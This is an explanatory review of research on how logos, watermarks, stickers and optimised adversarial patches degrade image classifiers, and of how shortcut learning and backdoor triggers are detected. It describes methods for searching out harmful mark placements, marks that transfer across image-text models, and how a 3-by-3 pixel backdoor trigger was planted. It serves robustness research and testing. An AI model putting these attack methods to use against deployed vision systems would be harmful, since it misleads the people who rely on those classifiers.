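Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg (2018), in *LaVAN*, tested whether a patch can mislead a classifier without covering the object. They placed 42 by 42 pixel patches near the corners of 299 by 299 pixel photographs. Each patch covered 2 percent of the image, a smaller share than the logo in the running example. The classifier was Inception v3, a leading convolutional network at the time.

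The first experiment used a separate patch for each of about 100 combinations of photograph, position and intended wrong class. The network chose the intended class in 91 percent of cases and some wrong class in 98 percent. However, these patches could contain values brighter or darker than an image file can store, so no real overlay could reproduce them. They were also fragile, since moving a patch by a single pixel brought back the original answer.

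The second experiment is closer to a fixed logo. The researchers computed one patch for each of 14 classes, meant to work on any photograph, and tested the patches in the bottom right corner of 100 new photographs. With ordinary pixel values, the patches changed the original answer in 79 percent of cases and produced the intended class in 74 percent. Success depended heavily on the classes. On pictures of bananas, the "baseball" patch worked 98 percent of the time and the "volcano" patch 6 percent. Karmon and colleagues suggest that classes with a distinctive local pattern are easier to imitate in a small area than classes recognised by their overall structure.

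LaVAN shows that a small mark in the corner of an image can cause misclassification even when it covers nothing important. It doesn't show that ordinary marks do comparable damage, because every patch was optimised against the network under test.

Gu and colleagues compared adversarial patches with ordinary image corruptions, which are not optimised to fool a classifier. They trained two vision transformers and two convolutional networks with matching methods, and used only photographs that both networks in a pair classified correctly. When they applied standard corruptions at the strongest setting to 32 of an image's 196 patches, or 16 percent of the image, the networks misclassified 2 to 7 percent of photographs. Four adversarial patches, covering 2 percent of the image, caused errors on 87 to 100 percent.

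A single adversarial patch covering 0.5 percent of the image misled ResNet-50 on 31 percent of photographs and a transformer of similar size on 62 percent. A small broadcast logo covers slightly more of the image. Adversarial patches worked best near the centre against convolutional networks, but their position made little difference against transformers. Placing an overlay in a corner may therefore reduce its effect somewhat on convolutional networks but hardly at all on transformers, although the patches tested were not ordinary logos.

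A mark optimised to fool a classifier can look like an ordinary scrawl or logo, so its appearance is a poor guide to its effect. *Generating Visually Realistic Adversarial Patch* (2023) shows pairs of original marks and optimised look-alikes. In its examples, the original mark doesn't change the prediction of ResNet-18, a small convolutional network, but the look-alike makes it wrong.

An attribution map, which shows how much each image region contributed to a prediction, may not help much either. Brown and colleagues thought that their patches worked by being far more conspicuous to the network than real objects. Karmon and colleagues checked this by mapping the pixels to which the prediction was most sensitive, and found that the maps often gave the patch little weight. In tests by Gu and colleagues with patches of 32 by 32 pixels, the most sensitive pixel lay inside the patch in about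 8 percent of cases for the larger transformer and 0.3 percent for ResNet-50. A map that gives a logo little weight is therefore weak evidence that the logo is harmless. Classifying the image with and without the logo is a more direct test.

Brown and colleagues also tested a picture of a real toaster, which was much less effective than the computed toaster patch at making networks classify images as toasters. The picture is closer to a logo that happens to depict an object, so the result suggests that resemblance alone has less effect on a classifier than optimisation.

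### Real watermarks in optimised positions

The main experiment in *Adv-watermark* used the classifier's output probabilities to search for a harmful position and opacity for a mark on each of 1,000 photographs. The marks were the university logos, five logos of a computing conference, and text in five colours. They were between 39 and 78 percent opaque, so all were clearly visible.

University logos that covered about a sixteenth of the image changed the prediction in 69 percent of cases, averaged over five convolutional networks from the 2010s. When the logos covered four ninths of the image, the rate was 97 percent. The conference logos are wider than they are tall, and in the smallest setting they covered only 2 to 3 percent of a square image, about as much as the running example's logo. They still changed the prediction in 60 percent of cases, and the rates for individual networks ranged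 from 52 to 69 percent.

These figures show how much damage a search over three numbers can do. The study gives no success rates for the same marks in random or fixed positions, so it doesn't show how much damage the logos do by themselves. The search could also place a mark over the object, so some successes may have come from hiding a decisive detail.

A second experiment, on face recognition, ruled out that possibility by allowing the mark only in strips on either side of the face. A university logo changed the answer in 62 percent of cases when it was a quarter of the image's width or height, and in 54 percent when it was an eighth, covering at most 1.6 percent of the image. The logo evidently did not need to cover the face, though the search could still choose the best place within the strips.

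The study has much less evidence on real broadcast logos. The researchers confined several television logos to the upper right corner and ran the search again, but they show only eight altered photographs and give no rates. In several of the eight, the classifier confuses similar classes, such as wood rabbit and hare, minibus and minivan, or standard and miniature poodle. Such classes often have similar logits, so one would expect these errors if small marks mainly change predictions that were already close, though eight chosen examples can't confirm this.

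The researchers also compared optimised and ordinary placements of the mark on 30 photographs. In VGG16, the mark's relative effect on the features grew from layer to layer with both placements, but in the top layer it was much larger with the optimised one. A mark's position can therefore matter a great deal even if its design stays the same.

Cao and colleagues argue that transparency weakens a watermark attack when the mark is small, especially on video. This fits the blending formula, in which halving the opacity halves the change in every pixel. Broadcast logos are often both small and semi-transparent, so the attack success rates for solid watermarks probably overstate the danger from logos.

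### How selection makes a worst case

An attacker can find a harmful change by trying ordinary transformations instead of calculating a change to each pixel. Engstrom and colleagues rotated ImageNet photographs by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about a tenth of their size. They tried 775 combinations per photograph and counted a photograph as correct only if ResNet-50 classified every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 76 to 31 percent because each photograph was scored on its worst transformation.

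Trying many logos can flip more predictions than any single logo does, depending on how much the affected images overlap. Suppose a tester has 100 logos, and each flips the predictions for 2 percent of images. If the flips are independent, the chance that none of the logos flips the prediction for a given image is 0.98 to the power of 100, or about 13 percent, so trying all 100 flips the predictions for about 87 percent of images. If every logo flips the same images, trying all 100 still flips only 2 percent.

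The truth probably lies between the two, because images with small margins are easier to flip. Suppose one image in ten is vulnerable and each logo has a 20 percent chance of flipping it, while the other nine never flip. Each logo again flips 2 percent of images on average, but all the logos together can flip at most 10 percent.

| Logos tried | Same images always flip | One image in ten is vulnerable | Independent flips |
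|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 2% | 9% | 18% |
| 100 | 2% | 10% | 87% |

A tester can find out which pattern holds by recording which logos change each image's predicted class. If the number of images changed by at least one logo soon stops rising as more logos are added, a limited group of images is at risk. The tester can search positions in the same way. The running example's logo fits into a 224 by 224 image in 34,225 positions, but neighbouring positions usually have similar effects, so they are far from independent trials.

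Choosing one logo for a whole set of images is different from choosing the worst logo for each image. Suppose a tester tries 100 logos on the same 1,000 images, and each logo has a true flip rate of 2 percent, meaning it changes the classifier's label on 2 percent of images. The logo that looks worst in this test will typically show a flip rate of about 3 percent by chance. The tester should measure it again on new images before calling it dangerous.

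Logos differ in their effect on models by more than chance would explain. In *SLANT*, logos selected for their effect on image-text models did serious damage, while random logos from the same collection changed little. *Web Artifact Attacks Disrupt Vision Language Models* (2025) reports that marks selected on one such model kept up to 90 percent of their effect on another, so an attacker may not need access to the target model. For a channel with an established logo, the result for random logos is the better starting guess, unless that logo happens to be one of the harmful ones.

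### Are logos natural adversarial examples?

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) introduced that term for "real-world, unmodified, and naturally occurring examples" that greatly reduce a classifier's accuracy. They collected photographs from the web, discarded those that ResNet-50 classified correctly, and chose 7,500 clear pictures from the rest. DenseNet-121, which they hadn't used for the selection, got only about 2 percent of them right. Training on norm-bounded noise barely helped, and the strongest version of this training cut accuracy on ordinary photographs from 89 to 82 percent.

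The term "natural adversarial example" applies to whole, unmodified images, not to logos themselves, even though logos are common and nobody designs them to deceive software. A frame recorded from television with the channel's logo already on it counts as unmodified, but a clean photograph no longer does once a researcher pastes the same logo onto it. Optimising the logo's position takes the image even further from the definition.

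The television frame must also cause an error, and the label is informative about logos only if the logo causes that error. Hendrycks and colleagues collected photographs that classifiers get wrong for many reasons, including misleading backgrounds, fog and, in one illustrated case, a frame laid over the picture. To establish that a logo is responsible, a tester needs the same television frame without the logo, ideally from the broadcaster's clean recording. Digitally removing the logo is second best because the repair may itself affect the prediction.

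Even where the label fits, it does not show how often such failures occur. For the class "dragonfly", the researchers kept 80 of 81,413 images. An archive could likewise yield a striking collection of frames that a classifier gets wrong because of a logo, even if the logo's flip rate across the archive were well under 1 percent.

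## How much accuracy do classifiers lose when an overlay is added?

The most direct experiment would paste real channel logos onto labelled photographs, at their normal size, place and opacity, and compare a classifier's accuracy with and without them. Two searches of research preprints and one of the wider web found no such study, though one may exist, for instance inside a broadcasting company. The available measurements used visible watermarks, photographic patches and stickers, so they are only indirect evidence about broadcast logos.

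Two studies come close to measuring this loss. *Adv-watermark* tested television logos, but only in optimised settings, and it reported no error rate. *SLANT* pasted the logos of brands and organisations onto ImageNet photographs and tested image-text models, the family that includes CLIP. For each of four classes (traffic light, parachute, iPod and starfish), it picked the logos that most increased predictions of that class, so losses measured this way are close to a worst case. For "iPod", the search repeatedly returned Apple's logo.

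### ImageNet-W: one watermark on every test image

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) provides the most informative measurements. Its benchmark, ImageNet-W, adds the same visible watermark to every photograph in ImageNet's validation set, which has 50 images for each of 1,000 classes. The watermark is the Chinese word for "shortcut", written three times in thin white strokes at half opacity.

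On a 224 by 224 image, the characters are 36 pixels high and start 2 pixels from the left edge, about 90 pixels from the top. Six characters fill a strip of roughly 216 by 36 pixels, or 15 percent of the image, although the strokes cover much less. The researchers scale the text to the image that the model receives, so cropping can't remove it.

Other things being equal, a logo in the corner of a television frame should do less harm than this watermark. A broadcast logo of 150 by 100 pixels has less than a twentieth of the strip's area. The strip also crosses about 14 of the 49 cells in the pooling calculation, compared with 4 for the logo in the running example. To change a prediction with a margin of 3, the wrong class's score would have to exceed the correct class's by an average of more than 7.5 across the strip's 14 cells, or more than 33.75 across the logo's 4.

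The overlaid text imitates the Chinese watermarks found on carton photographs in ImageNet's training set but not in its validation set. The table covers a selection of the models tested. It gives each model's loss of accuracy over all 1,000 classes, its gain in accuracy on the carton class alone, and the rise in the average probability it assigns to "carton" across all images.

| Model | Clean accuracy | Loss with watermark (points) | Gain on carton images (points) | Rise in average "carton" probability (points) |
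|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, convolutional | 76.1% | 26.7 | 40 | 7.56 |
| RegNet, larger convolutional | 80.8% | 14.1 | 32 | 3.74 |
| RegNet, pretrained on a billion images (SEER) | 83.3% | 6.5 | 18 | 0.56 |
| ViT-B/32, vision transformer | 75.9% | 8.7 | 34 | 1.20 |
| ViT-L/16, larger transformer | 79.6% | 6.2 | 34 | 0.82 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, zero-shot | 76.5% | 4.4 | 12 | 0.01 |
| ViT-H/14, pretrained by filling in hidden patches (MAE) | 86.9% | 3.5 | 30 | 0.43 |
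| ViT-H/14, pretrained on 3.6 billion images (SWAG) | 88.5% | 3.1 | 18 | 0.35 |

The watermark reduced ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1 to 49.4 percent, a net loss of about a third of its correct answers. The largest transformers lost 3 to 5 points. The paper's average loss is 10.7 points, but 7 of the 19 models in its main comparison are versions of ResNet-50 trained differently. The other 12 lost 6.2 points on average, which better reflects the watermark's effect on the stronger models of the time.

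The watermark raised ResNet-50's average probability for "carton" from 0.07 percent to 7.6 percent. This strongly suggests that the watermark acts as false evidence for that class, and in one of the paper's examples a goldfish was classified as a carton. But such errors are probably a minority. If the share of images labelled "carton" rose by about as much as the probability, those images would account for less than a third of the 26.7 points lost, and the rest would have gone to other classes. *Mark My Words* (2023) supports this reading, as it found that Chinese watermarks affect many ImageNet classes besides "carton" in all the networks it studied.

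For CLIP, the probability of "carton" rose by only 0.01 points while accuracy fell by 4.4, so the carton shortcut can't explain much of the loss. The evidence that CLIP uses the shortcut at all is its 12-point gain on carton images, which amounts to 6 of the 50 photographs in the class. One photograph changes any figure in that column by 2 points, so small differences between models there mean little.

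### How much the wording matters

Li, Evtimov and colleagues also tried other texts on ResNet-50, in the same place, font and size.

| Watermark text | Loss (points) | Gain on carton images (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese, "shortcut" three times | 26.6 | 40 |
| Korean, "shortcut" twice | 12.3 | 34 |
| Arabic, "shortcut" | 7.8 | 4 |
| English, "shortcut" | 6.4 | 8 |
| Chinese, the numbers one to six | 6.1 | 22 |
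| Latin letters, a to l | 5.5 | 4 |
| Japanese, "shortcut" | 2.7 | 18 |

Every watermark text did some harm, but the most harmful did ten times as much as the least, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the characters. These results only partly support the conclusion of Li, Evtimov and colleagues that the presence of a watermark causes the effect, not its content. The researchers suggest that dense characters resemble the carton watermarks more closely. But dense characters also put more white on the image than simple ones, and a line of Latin letters is shorter than six Chinese characters in the same font size. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the shape of the text from the amount of image it alters.

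The benchmark uses the first text partly because it caused the largest losses of the seven candidate marks. The widely quoted drop of 26.7 points is for this text. The other six marks lowered the same network's accuracy by 6.8 points on average, which is closer to what to expect from a watermark that wasn't chosen for its effect.

All of these models date from 2023 or earlier. *SwordBench* applied similar watermarks to CLIP, DINOv2 and SigLIP, using ten classes such as "tractor", "goldfish" and "pizza". Because it uses only the most harmful pairs of object and word, its results don't show how much accuracy newer models would lose on ImageNet-W. They do show that some text overlays still harm models with large-scale pretraining. A current model would probably lose a few points on ImageNet-W, as the strongest models in the original comparison did, but this is an extrapolation.

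### LAION-C: hundreds of small patches

In *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) tested 58 models on six kinds of distortion that are rare even in huge collections of web images. For one of them, called stickers, they cut 16-by-16-pixel patches from other ImageNet photographs and scattered them at random over the test image, at five levels of severity.

| Level | Patches | Share of the object hidden |
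|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 66% |
| 2 | 200 | 77% |
| 3 | 400 | 86% |
| 4 | 600 | 90% |
| 5 | 1,200 | 92% |

Even the mildest level hides most of the object, and each patch adds a fragment of an unrelated picture that can mislead the classifier. A broadcast logo, by contrast, is a single mark that usually leaves the object visible.

The models had to choose among 16 broad classes, such as "dog", "boat" and "fruit", so guessing would give 6.25 percent accuracy. Averaged over the five levels, ResNet-50's accuracy was 7.0 percent. The best model listed, a very large transformer called EVA, reached 53.4 percent. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, two general-purpose models from 2024 that accept images, reached 36.5 and 38.1 percent.

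The paper also reports one large transformer's accuracy at five levels, falling from 97.3 percent with 100 patches to 8.1 percent with 1,200. The five figures average 45 percent, but the paper's summary gives the same model 24.6 percent for stickers. The steep decline is plausible, but this mismatch makes the exact accuracy at any level unreliable.

People struggled with these images too. In a laboratory test, 19 students looked at each distorted image for 2.5 seconds before choosing a class. They averaged 29.1 percent accuracy on the sticker images, and the best student reached 35.7 percent. A model's wrong answer on these images is therefore weak evidence of poor robustness. Li, Klein and colleagues think some models beat people by using bits of background visible between the patches, so a high score may reflect skill at guessing from the surroundings rather than an ability to ignore overlays.

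### Stickers on traffic signs

Bayzidi, Smajic and colleagues (2022), in *Traffic Sign Classifiers Under Physical World Realistic Sticker Occlusions*, compared random sticker positions with carefully chosen ones. They trained 11 convolutional networks on German traffic signs in 43 classes and digitally added ordinary-looking stickers to signs from five of those classes. For realism, they matched the stickers' brightness, contrast and blur to each photograph. All the stickers lay on the sign itself, so the study did not test marks in a corner of the image.

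With random placement, which the researchers repeated 100 times for each experiment, up to five stickers covering as much as 20 percent of the sign caused no significant drop. They then searched for the most harmful arrangement. The procedure tries every sticker in the pool at 100 random positions, keeps the sticker and position that raise the network's error measure the most, and repeats the process for the next sticker. When the researchers tuned the arrangement to the network under test, the scores of the 11 networks fell to between 9 and 39 percent. (The scores are mean average precision, which the study uses as its measure of accuracy.)

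The loss of accuracy depended on what the stickers covered. Only the digit 3 distinguishes a 30 km/h sign from signs for 20 or 80, so a sticker over it leaves the classifier no way to tell them apart. A stop sign has both a word and an octagonal outline that no other sign in the collection shares. In outdoor tests with real stickers, filmed from a car approaching the signs, accuracy on the 30 km/h sign fell from 98 to under 1 percent, while accuracy on the stop sign stayed at 100 percent.

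The outdoor tests also included an adversarial patch of the kind Brown and colleagues introduced. The patch covered 24 percent of the signs' area, compared with 18 percent for the ordinary stickers, yet accuracy stayed above 99 percent on all five signs. This is good evidence that hiding the decisive detail mattered more than adding a conspicuous pattern. However, the researchers could test only two or three networks per sign outdoors. The result may also be particular to traffic signs, which are designed to differ in a few simple features. A photograph of a dog contains many cues, and a small sticker is less likely to hide all of them.

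### Networks trained on watermarked images

Hong, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On the Feasibility of Training Neural Networks with Visibly Watermarked Dataset*, asked whether the owner of an image collection could watermark it and still let others train on it. They added a visible watermark to CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten classes, and trained three convolutional networks on the marked images.

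| Network | Trained on clean images | Trained with mark at blending value 0.5 | Trained with mark at blending value 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 82.7% | 78.5% | 73.5% |
| VGG16 | 94.0% | 92.7% | 92.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 95.4% | 94.9% | 94.7% |

AlexNet, the weakest network, lost 4.2 points with the fainter mark and 9.2 with the stronger one. ResNet-50 lost less than a point in both cases. The experiment measures how much the mark interfered with learning, not how a finished classifier reacts to a new mark. A watermark that appears in every class also doesn't help predict the label, so training doesn't teach the network to treat it as evidence for one class. The result is further limited because Hong and colleagues don't state whether they tested the networks on images with the mark, which was already in the training data, or on clean images, in which case the loss came from training on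 damaged pictures.

The results still suggest that a mark spread evenly over the training data need not reduce accuracy much. The same might hold for an archive in which every frame has the same channel logo, but only if the classifier trains on that archive and the logo doesn't vary with the programme's subject.

### What each study can separate

The four studies used such different marks and procedures that their losses span almost the whole possible range.

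| Study | Mark | Area covered | Position | Models | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Evtimov and colleagues | semi-transparent Chinese text | strip of about 15% of the image, with thin strokes | across the middle | 19 convolutional networks and transformers | loss of 3 to 27 points |
| Li, Klein and colleagues | 100 to 1,200 photographic patches | 66 to 92% of the object | random, over the whole image | 58 models, mostly convolutional networks and transformers | 7 to 53% correct among models listed |
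| Bayzidi and colleagues, random | up to 5 realistic stickers | up to 20% of the sign | random, on the sign | 11 convolutional networks | no significant drop |
| Bayzidi and colleagues, chosen | realistic stickers | about 18% of the sign in outdoor tests | most harmful found, on the sign | 11 convolutional networks | scores of 9 to 39% |
| Hong and colleagues | watermark in training images | not stated | fixed | 3 convolutional networks | loss of 0.5 to 9 points |

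None of these studies varied only the size of a mark. LAION-C comes nearest, but its extra patches add edges and fragments of other objects as well as coverage. The larger logos in *Adv-watermark* did more damage than the smaller ones, though the search could choose a new position for each size. Bigger marks probably do more harm generally, since they alter more features and hide more of the scene. It is unknown how quickly the loss shrinks towards the 0.7 percent of a small broadcast logo.

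Only the CIFAR-10 experiment varied *opacity* on its own, and it did so during training. Doubling the blending value doubled AlexNet's loss but hardly affected VGG16. A fainter logo should usually do less harm to an already trained classifier too, but ImageNet-W can't be used to test this because it has only one mark, at half opacity.

The traffic-sign study gives the clearest evidence on position, but its search chose both the stickers and their places, so some of the difference between random and chosen placement may come from the stickers' appearance. Hong and colleagues shifted the watermark between training images and found no consistent effect. At a blending value of 0.5, the shifts reduced AlexNet's accuracy loss from 4.2 to 2.6 points, but at 1.0 they increased ResNet-50's from 0.7 to 1.7. No study compared the same mark in the centre and in a corner, the comparison that matters most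 for television.

How much accuracy an architecture loses to a watermark depends on how the network was trained. In the ImageNet-W results, ResNet-50 lost 26.7 points and the transformer ViT-B/32 lost 8.7, although both were trained on ImageNet and have almost the same accuracy on clean images. Part of this gap may come from differences in training, since versions of ResNet-50 trained with other methods lost between 14.8 and 20.7 points. With MoCo v3, a method that learns from images without labels, ResNet-50 lost 6 points less than with ordinary training, while the transformer ViT-B/16 lost 9 points more.

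Bayzidi and colleagues trained all 11 networks with the same optimiser, learning rate and number of passes over the data, so their comparison is less affected by differences in training. The two VGG networks, which have an older design, were the most robust to the stickers, and ResNet-18 was the least. All the networks were convolutional, so the study can't show whether transformers are more robust.

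The effect of *training data* is even harder to isolate. The RegNet pretrained on a billion images lost less than half as much on ImageNet-W as the one trained on ImageNet alone, but the pretraining method differed as well as the data. Two CLIP models of the same size, trained on different web collections, allow a closer comparison. They lost similar amounts, 4.4 and 4.9 points, possibly because watermarked cartons are common on the web and occur in both collections.

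Researchers can deliberately link a mark to a label. In *Peel, Don't Whack* (2026), a semi-transparent "© PHOTOSTOCK" watermark and the background were both strong but imperfect clues to the type of bird in the training photographs. ResNet-50 came to rely on both. It correctly classified 98.9 percent of images that followed the training pattern, but only 66.5 percent in the group where it did worst. The watermark accounts for only part of that gap, because the network relied more on the background. Covering one clue also made the network rely more on the other. Li, Evtimov and colleagues had already found this trade-off with ImageNet-W.

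### Why losses from different marks can't be ranked

The comparison table cannot show whether patches, watermarks or stickers reduce accuracy most, because the studies count errors differently. If an overlay makes a classifier label a standard poodle as a miniature poodle, that counts as an error in ImageNet-W, where the two breeds are separate classes, but not in LAION-C, where both are dogs. The same mark on the same photographs could therefore cause a sizeable loss of accuracy with 1,000 narrow classes and almost none with 16 broad ones.

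The measured loss depends just as much on how the researchers chose the mark. Tests with a random sticker, the worst of seven texts and the worst arrangement found in thousands of trials measure different things. Random stickers on traffic signs reduced accuracy less than the text in ImageNet-W did, but the same stickers became a severe threat when researchers searched for the most harmful arrangement. Neither result shows which kind of mark is more harmful in ordinary use.

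Model rankings can also reverse when the overlay changes. LAION-C has a second overlay test that uses 150 to 1,000 geometric shapes, such as circles and stars. The shapes hide about as much of the object as the patches do.

| Model | Correct with photographic patches | Correct with geometric shapes |
|---|---|---|
| BEiT v2, large transformer | 43.8% | 11.8% |
| CLIP-pretrained large transformer | 22.4% | 55.4% |
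| Average person | 29.1% | 34.3% |

BEiT trains by predicting hidden parts of images, which Li, Klein and colleagues suggest may help models cope with covered objects. That would explain why BEiT did well with the patches, but not why it did poorly with the shapes. If two models can rank in opposite order on two overlays that hide similar amounts of the object, their scores on either overlay are weak evidence of which model would handle a channel logo better.

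## Have real classifiers learned to treat watermarks as evidence?

Classifiers trained on at least two well-known photo collections have learned to use visible watermarks as evidence. One classifier recognised horses partly by a copyright tag, and networks trained on ImageNet associate Chinese text with cartons. Other evidence comes from artificial marks and from annotations on medical images. Broadcast logos could also become shortcuts, but the evidence for this is indirect.

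### Why training rewards a misleading mark

Suppose a training set has 10,000 images, and 500 of them (5 percent) show horses. A watermark appears on 20 percent of the horse images and 0.2 percent of the others. Then 100 horse images and 19 other images have the watermark, so 84 percent of the marked images (100 of 119) show horses.

A program that labels every marked image "horse" and every other image "not a horse" makes 419 errors, because it misses 400 unmarked horses and mislabels 19 marked images of other things. A program that never labels an image "horse" makes 500 errors. Training reduces a classifier's errors on these images, so it favours using the mark as evidence even though the mark has nothing to do with horses. This is called shortcut learning.

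By the same numbers, the mark is 100 times as common on horse images as on others in this training set. If the mark is otherwise unrelated to what the image shows, a classifier that sees it should raise the log-odds of "horse" (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a horse to the probability of no horse) by ln 100, or 4.6. When the mark is absent, the classifier should lower them by only 0.2, because most horse images lack the mark too.

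The mark does harm when it appears on a picture of something else. If a photograph of a car gives log-odds of -3 for "horse", the probability is about 5 percent. Adding the mark raises the log-odds by 4.6, to 1.6, and the probability to 83 percent.

Whether a classifier learns the shortcut also depends on how well it can recognise horses without the watermark. Training usually minimises a loss, the negative natural logarithm of the probability given to the right answer. If a classifier gives a marked horse image a probability of 60 percent based on the animal alone, the loss is 0.51, and using the mark cuts it to 0.007. If the animal alone already gives 99.9 percent, the loss is 0.001, and using the mark can reduce it by at most 0.001. This suggests that classifiers with weak features would rely on watermarks more than classifiers with strong ones.

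A classifier can learn to use a channel's logo as a shortcut if the channel shows one subject more often than other sources do. For example, if a sports channel supplies most of the ski-jumping frames in a training set, its logo predicts ski jumping.

### The copyright tag on horse photographs

The best-documented shortcut of this kind comes from PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs in 20 classes. The images came from the photo-sharing site Flickr. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Samek and Müller, 2019) reports that horse photographs on Flickr very often had a copyright watermark. Researchers used the benchmark for years without noticing these watermarks, which appeared at the bottom or bottom left of about a fifth of its horse images.

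In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) discovered the problem while comparing two classifiers. One was a convolutional network trained to classify ImageNet photographs and then further trained on PASCAL VOC. The other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that describes small patches of an image by the directions of their edges. It compares the patches with 256 typical patterns and summarises the differences in a long list of numbers, which a linear classifier turns into a score for each class.

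The Fisher-vector classifier summarizes the whole image, each of three strips and each of four quarters separately. Because the bottom-left quarter has its own summary, the classifier can give weight to letter-like edges there without doing so elsewhere. This makes a tag in a fixed corner particularly easy to learn.

The benchmark scores showed little sign of a problem. They measure average precision, which is high when a classifier ranks images of a class above other images.

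| | Fisher-vector classifier | Pretrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision on horses | 80.5% | 81.6% |
| Mean over all 20 classes | 60.0% | 72.1% |

The Fisher-vector classifier scored 12 points lower than the network on average but only 1 point lower on horses. In hindsight, the small gap on horses hinted that the classifier was relying on the tag. The tag was about as common in the test images as in the training images, so this shortcut raised the classifier's test score.

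In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) erased the tag from a horse photograph, and the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised a horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled the picture "horse". Erasing the tag had almost no effect on the pretrained network.

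The researchers also compared results on test images of horses with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier found a considerably larger share of the tagged horses than of the untagged ones, while the network's results were similar for both groups. This comparison is weaker evidence than erasing the tag, because the tagged photographs came from one horse-themed online collection and may have been easier to classify for other reasons. But it suggests that the effect went beyond a few striking examples.

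### How relevance propagation exposed the tag

Bach and colleagues found the tag with *layer-wise relevance propagation*, a way of computing attribution maps. The method starts with the score for one class and works backwards through the classifier, dividing the score among the units of each layer until it reaches the pixels. Each unit passes its share down in proportion to what the units below contributed to it:

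R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / Σ_k z_kj) R_j.

Here R_j is the relevance of unit j in the upper layer, and z_ij is the amount that unit i in the lower layer contributed to unit j. If a unit with a relevance of 4 received contributions of 6 and 2 from two lower units, those units receive relevances of 3 and 1. The total stays at 4. The basic version of the method preserves the total in this way at every layer, so the relevances of all pixels add up to the original score. Some pixels may have negative relevance, which counts against the class.

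A Fisher-vector classifier has no network layers, but it also computes its score in steps. The researchers divided the score among the numbers in the summary, divided those shares among the image patches behind them, and spread each patch's share evenly over its pixels. The resulting maps are coarser than the network's but detailed enough to locate a tag.

In the Fisher-vector map for a tagged horse photograph, nearly all the relevance lay in the bottom-left corner, and relevance in the average map for the class was concentrated there too. The network's map highlighted the horse and rider. Erasing the tag removed the relevance in the corner of the Fisher-vector map, but the network's map changed little.

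Bach and colleagues tested the maps by replacing image regions with random data, starting with the most relevant, and recording how fast the score fell. It fell faster than when they replaced regions in random order, so the maps contained information about what the classifier used, although beating a random order is a modest standard.

### Searching a whole collection for shortcuts

Looking through maps one by one is slow, and a person may overlook a pattern that appears in only some of them. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed *spectral relevance analysis*, or SpRAy, which groups similar attribution maps automatically. For each class, it works as follows:

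1. It computes a relevance map for every image and shrinks it to a standard size, such as 20 by 20 values.
2. It links each map to the few others that resemble it most.
3. It looks for groups of maps with many links inside the group and few to the rest.
4. A person examines examples from each group and decides whether the classifier has a good reason for its answers.

The number of groups comes from the eigenvalues of a matrix built from the links. If the maps form four entirely separate groups, exactly four eigenvalues are zero. If a few links connect the groups, four eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger, so the number of eigenvalues before the jump indicates the number of groups.

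SpRAy sorted the Fisher-vector classifier's relevance maps for horses into four groups. The relevance lay on a horse and rider in one group, and on wooden hurdles and other signs of a riding competition in another. In the other two, it lay on the copyright tag, with upright photographs in one group and wide ones in the other. Grouping the photographs themselves did not reveal the tag, which covers very few pixels. The network's horse maps formed only one dense group.

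SpRAy did find a different fault in the network. The researchers' software had made the photographs square by repeating the pixels along their borders. For aeroplane images this usually produced strips of plain blue, and the network had learned to use them as evidence for "aeroplane". Changing the way the software filled the borders strongly affected the network's output. This pretrained network could therefore also learn a meaningless pattern at the edge of an image, although the strips aren't overlays in the usual sense.

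Anders, Weber and colleagues (2020), in *Finding and Removing Clever Hans*, tested how reliably SpRAy finds known shortcuts. They trained ten networks on MNIST, a collection of white handwritten digits. For each network, they gave a fifth of the training images of one digit a distinctive colour, choosing a different digit each time. The networks were 98 to 99 percent accurate on ordinary digits, but when the researchers coloured every test image the same way, accuracy fell below 30 percent for five of them. Others lost much less, and the networks trained with coloured 2s or coloured 4s barely learned the link between colour and digit.

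The same share of images was coloured in each case, so the frequency of a mark alone doesn't determine how much a network relies on it. SpRAy detected the colour in most of the networks that relied on it, but missed it in the network for the digit 8, even though that network often mistook other coloured digits for 8s. A classifier may therefore rely on a shortcut even when SpRAy finds none.

The researchers found the same limitation on ImageNet. They scored each of the 1,000 classes by how clearly its attribution maps split into groups, then checked 103 classes by hand for suspicious features. High scores were a good indicator of such features, but a few of the 20 lowest-scoring classes also had them.

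Shortcuts can be harder to detect than deliberate tampering. Anders and colleagues added a 3 by 3 pixel patch to a quarter of the aeroplane photographs in CIFAR-10. In a second version, they added the patch to a tenth of all the photographs and relabelled those as aeroplanes. This creates a *backdoor*, a trigger that makes a network give a chosen answer. An existing method that looks for unusual feature values separated the relabelled images perfectly from the rest, but did no better than chance on the marked aeroplanes. A marked aeroplane still looks like an aeroplane, so its features aren't unusual for its class, and the same would be true of a ski-jumping frame with a sports channel's logo.

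### Are deep networks safer?

Lapuschkin and colleagues attribute the network's resistance to the horse tag largely to its earlier training. ImageNet includes zebras and sorrel horses, so the network already had features that responded to the animals and had little left to learn from PASCAL VOC. This fits the loss calculation, in which using a mark only slightly reduces the loss of a classifier that already recognises the object.

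But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pretraining. The researchers trained the Fisher-vector classifier on images from PASCAL VOC 2007 but gave the network images from the 2012 edition, where the tag may have been more or less common. The network also received smaller images, with a longer side of 256 pixels instead of up to 480, so a small tag would have been harder to see. Cropping is a less likely explanation, because the network's crops included the corners.

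A later experiment found signs of the same shortcut in a deep model. *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) introduced a convolutional network for detecting unusual images. The network scores how unusual each region of an image is and adds up the scores, so its attribution map is part of the calculation. The researchers trained it to treat ImageNet photographs as normal and PASCAL VOC horses as unusual. In some of the horse images, the watermark in the lower left corner scored highest, while the horse scored low. Bars and fences also scored highly.

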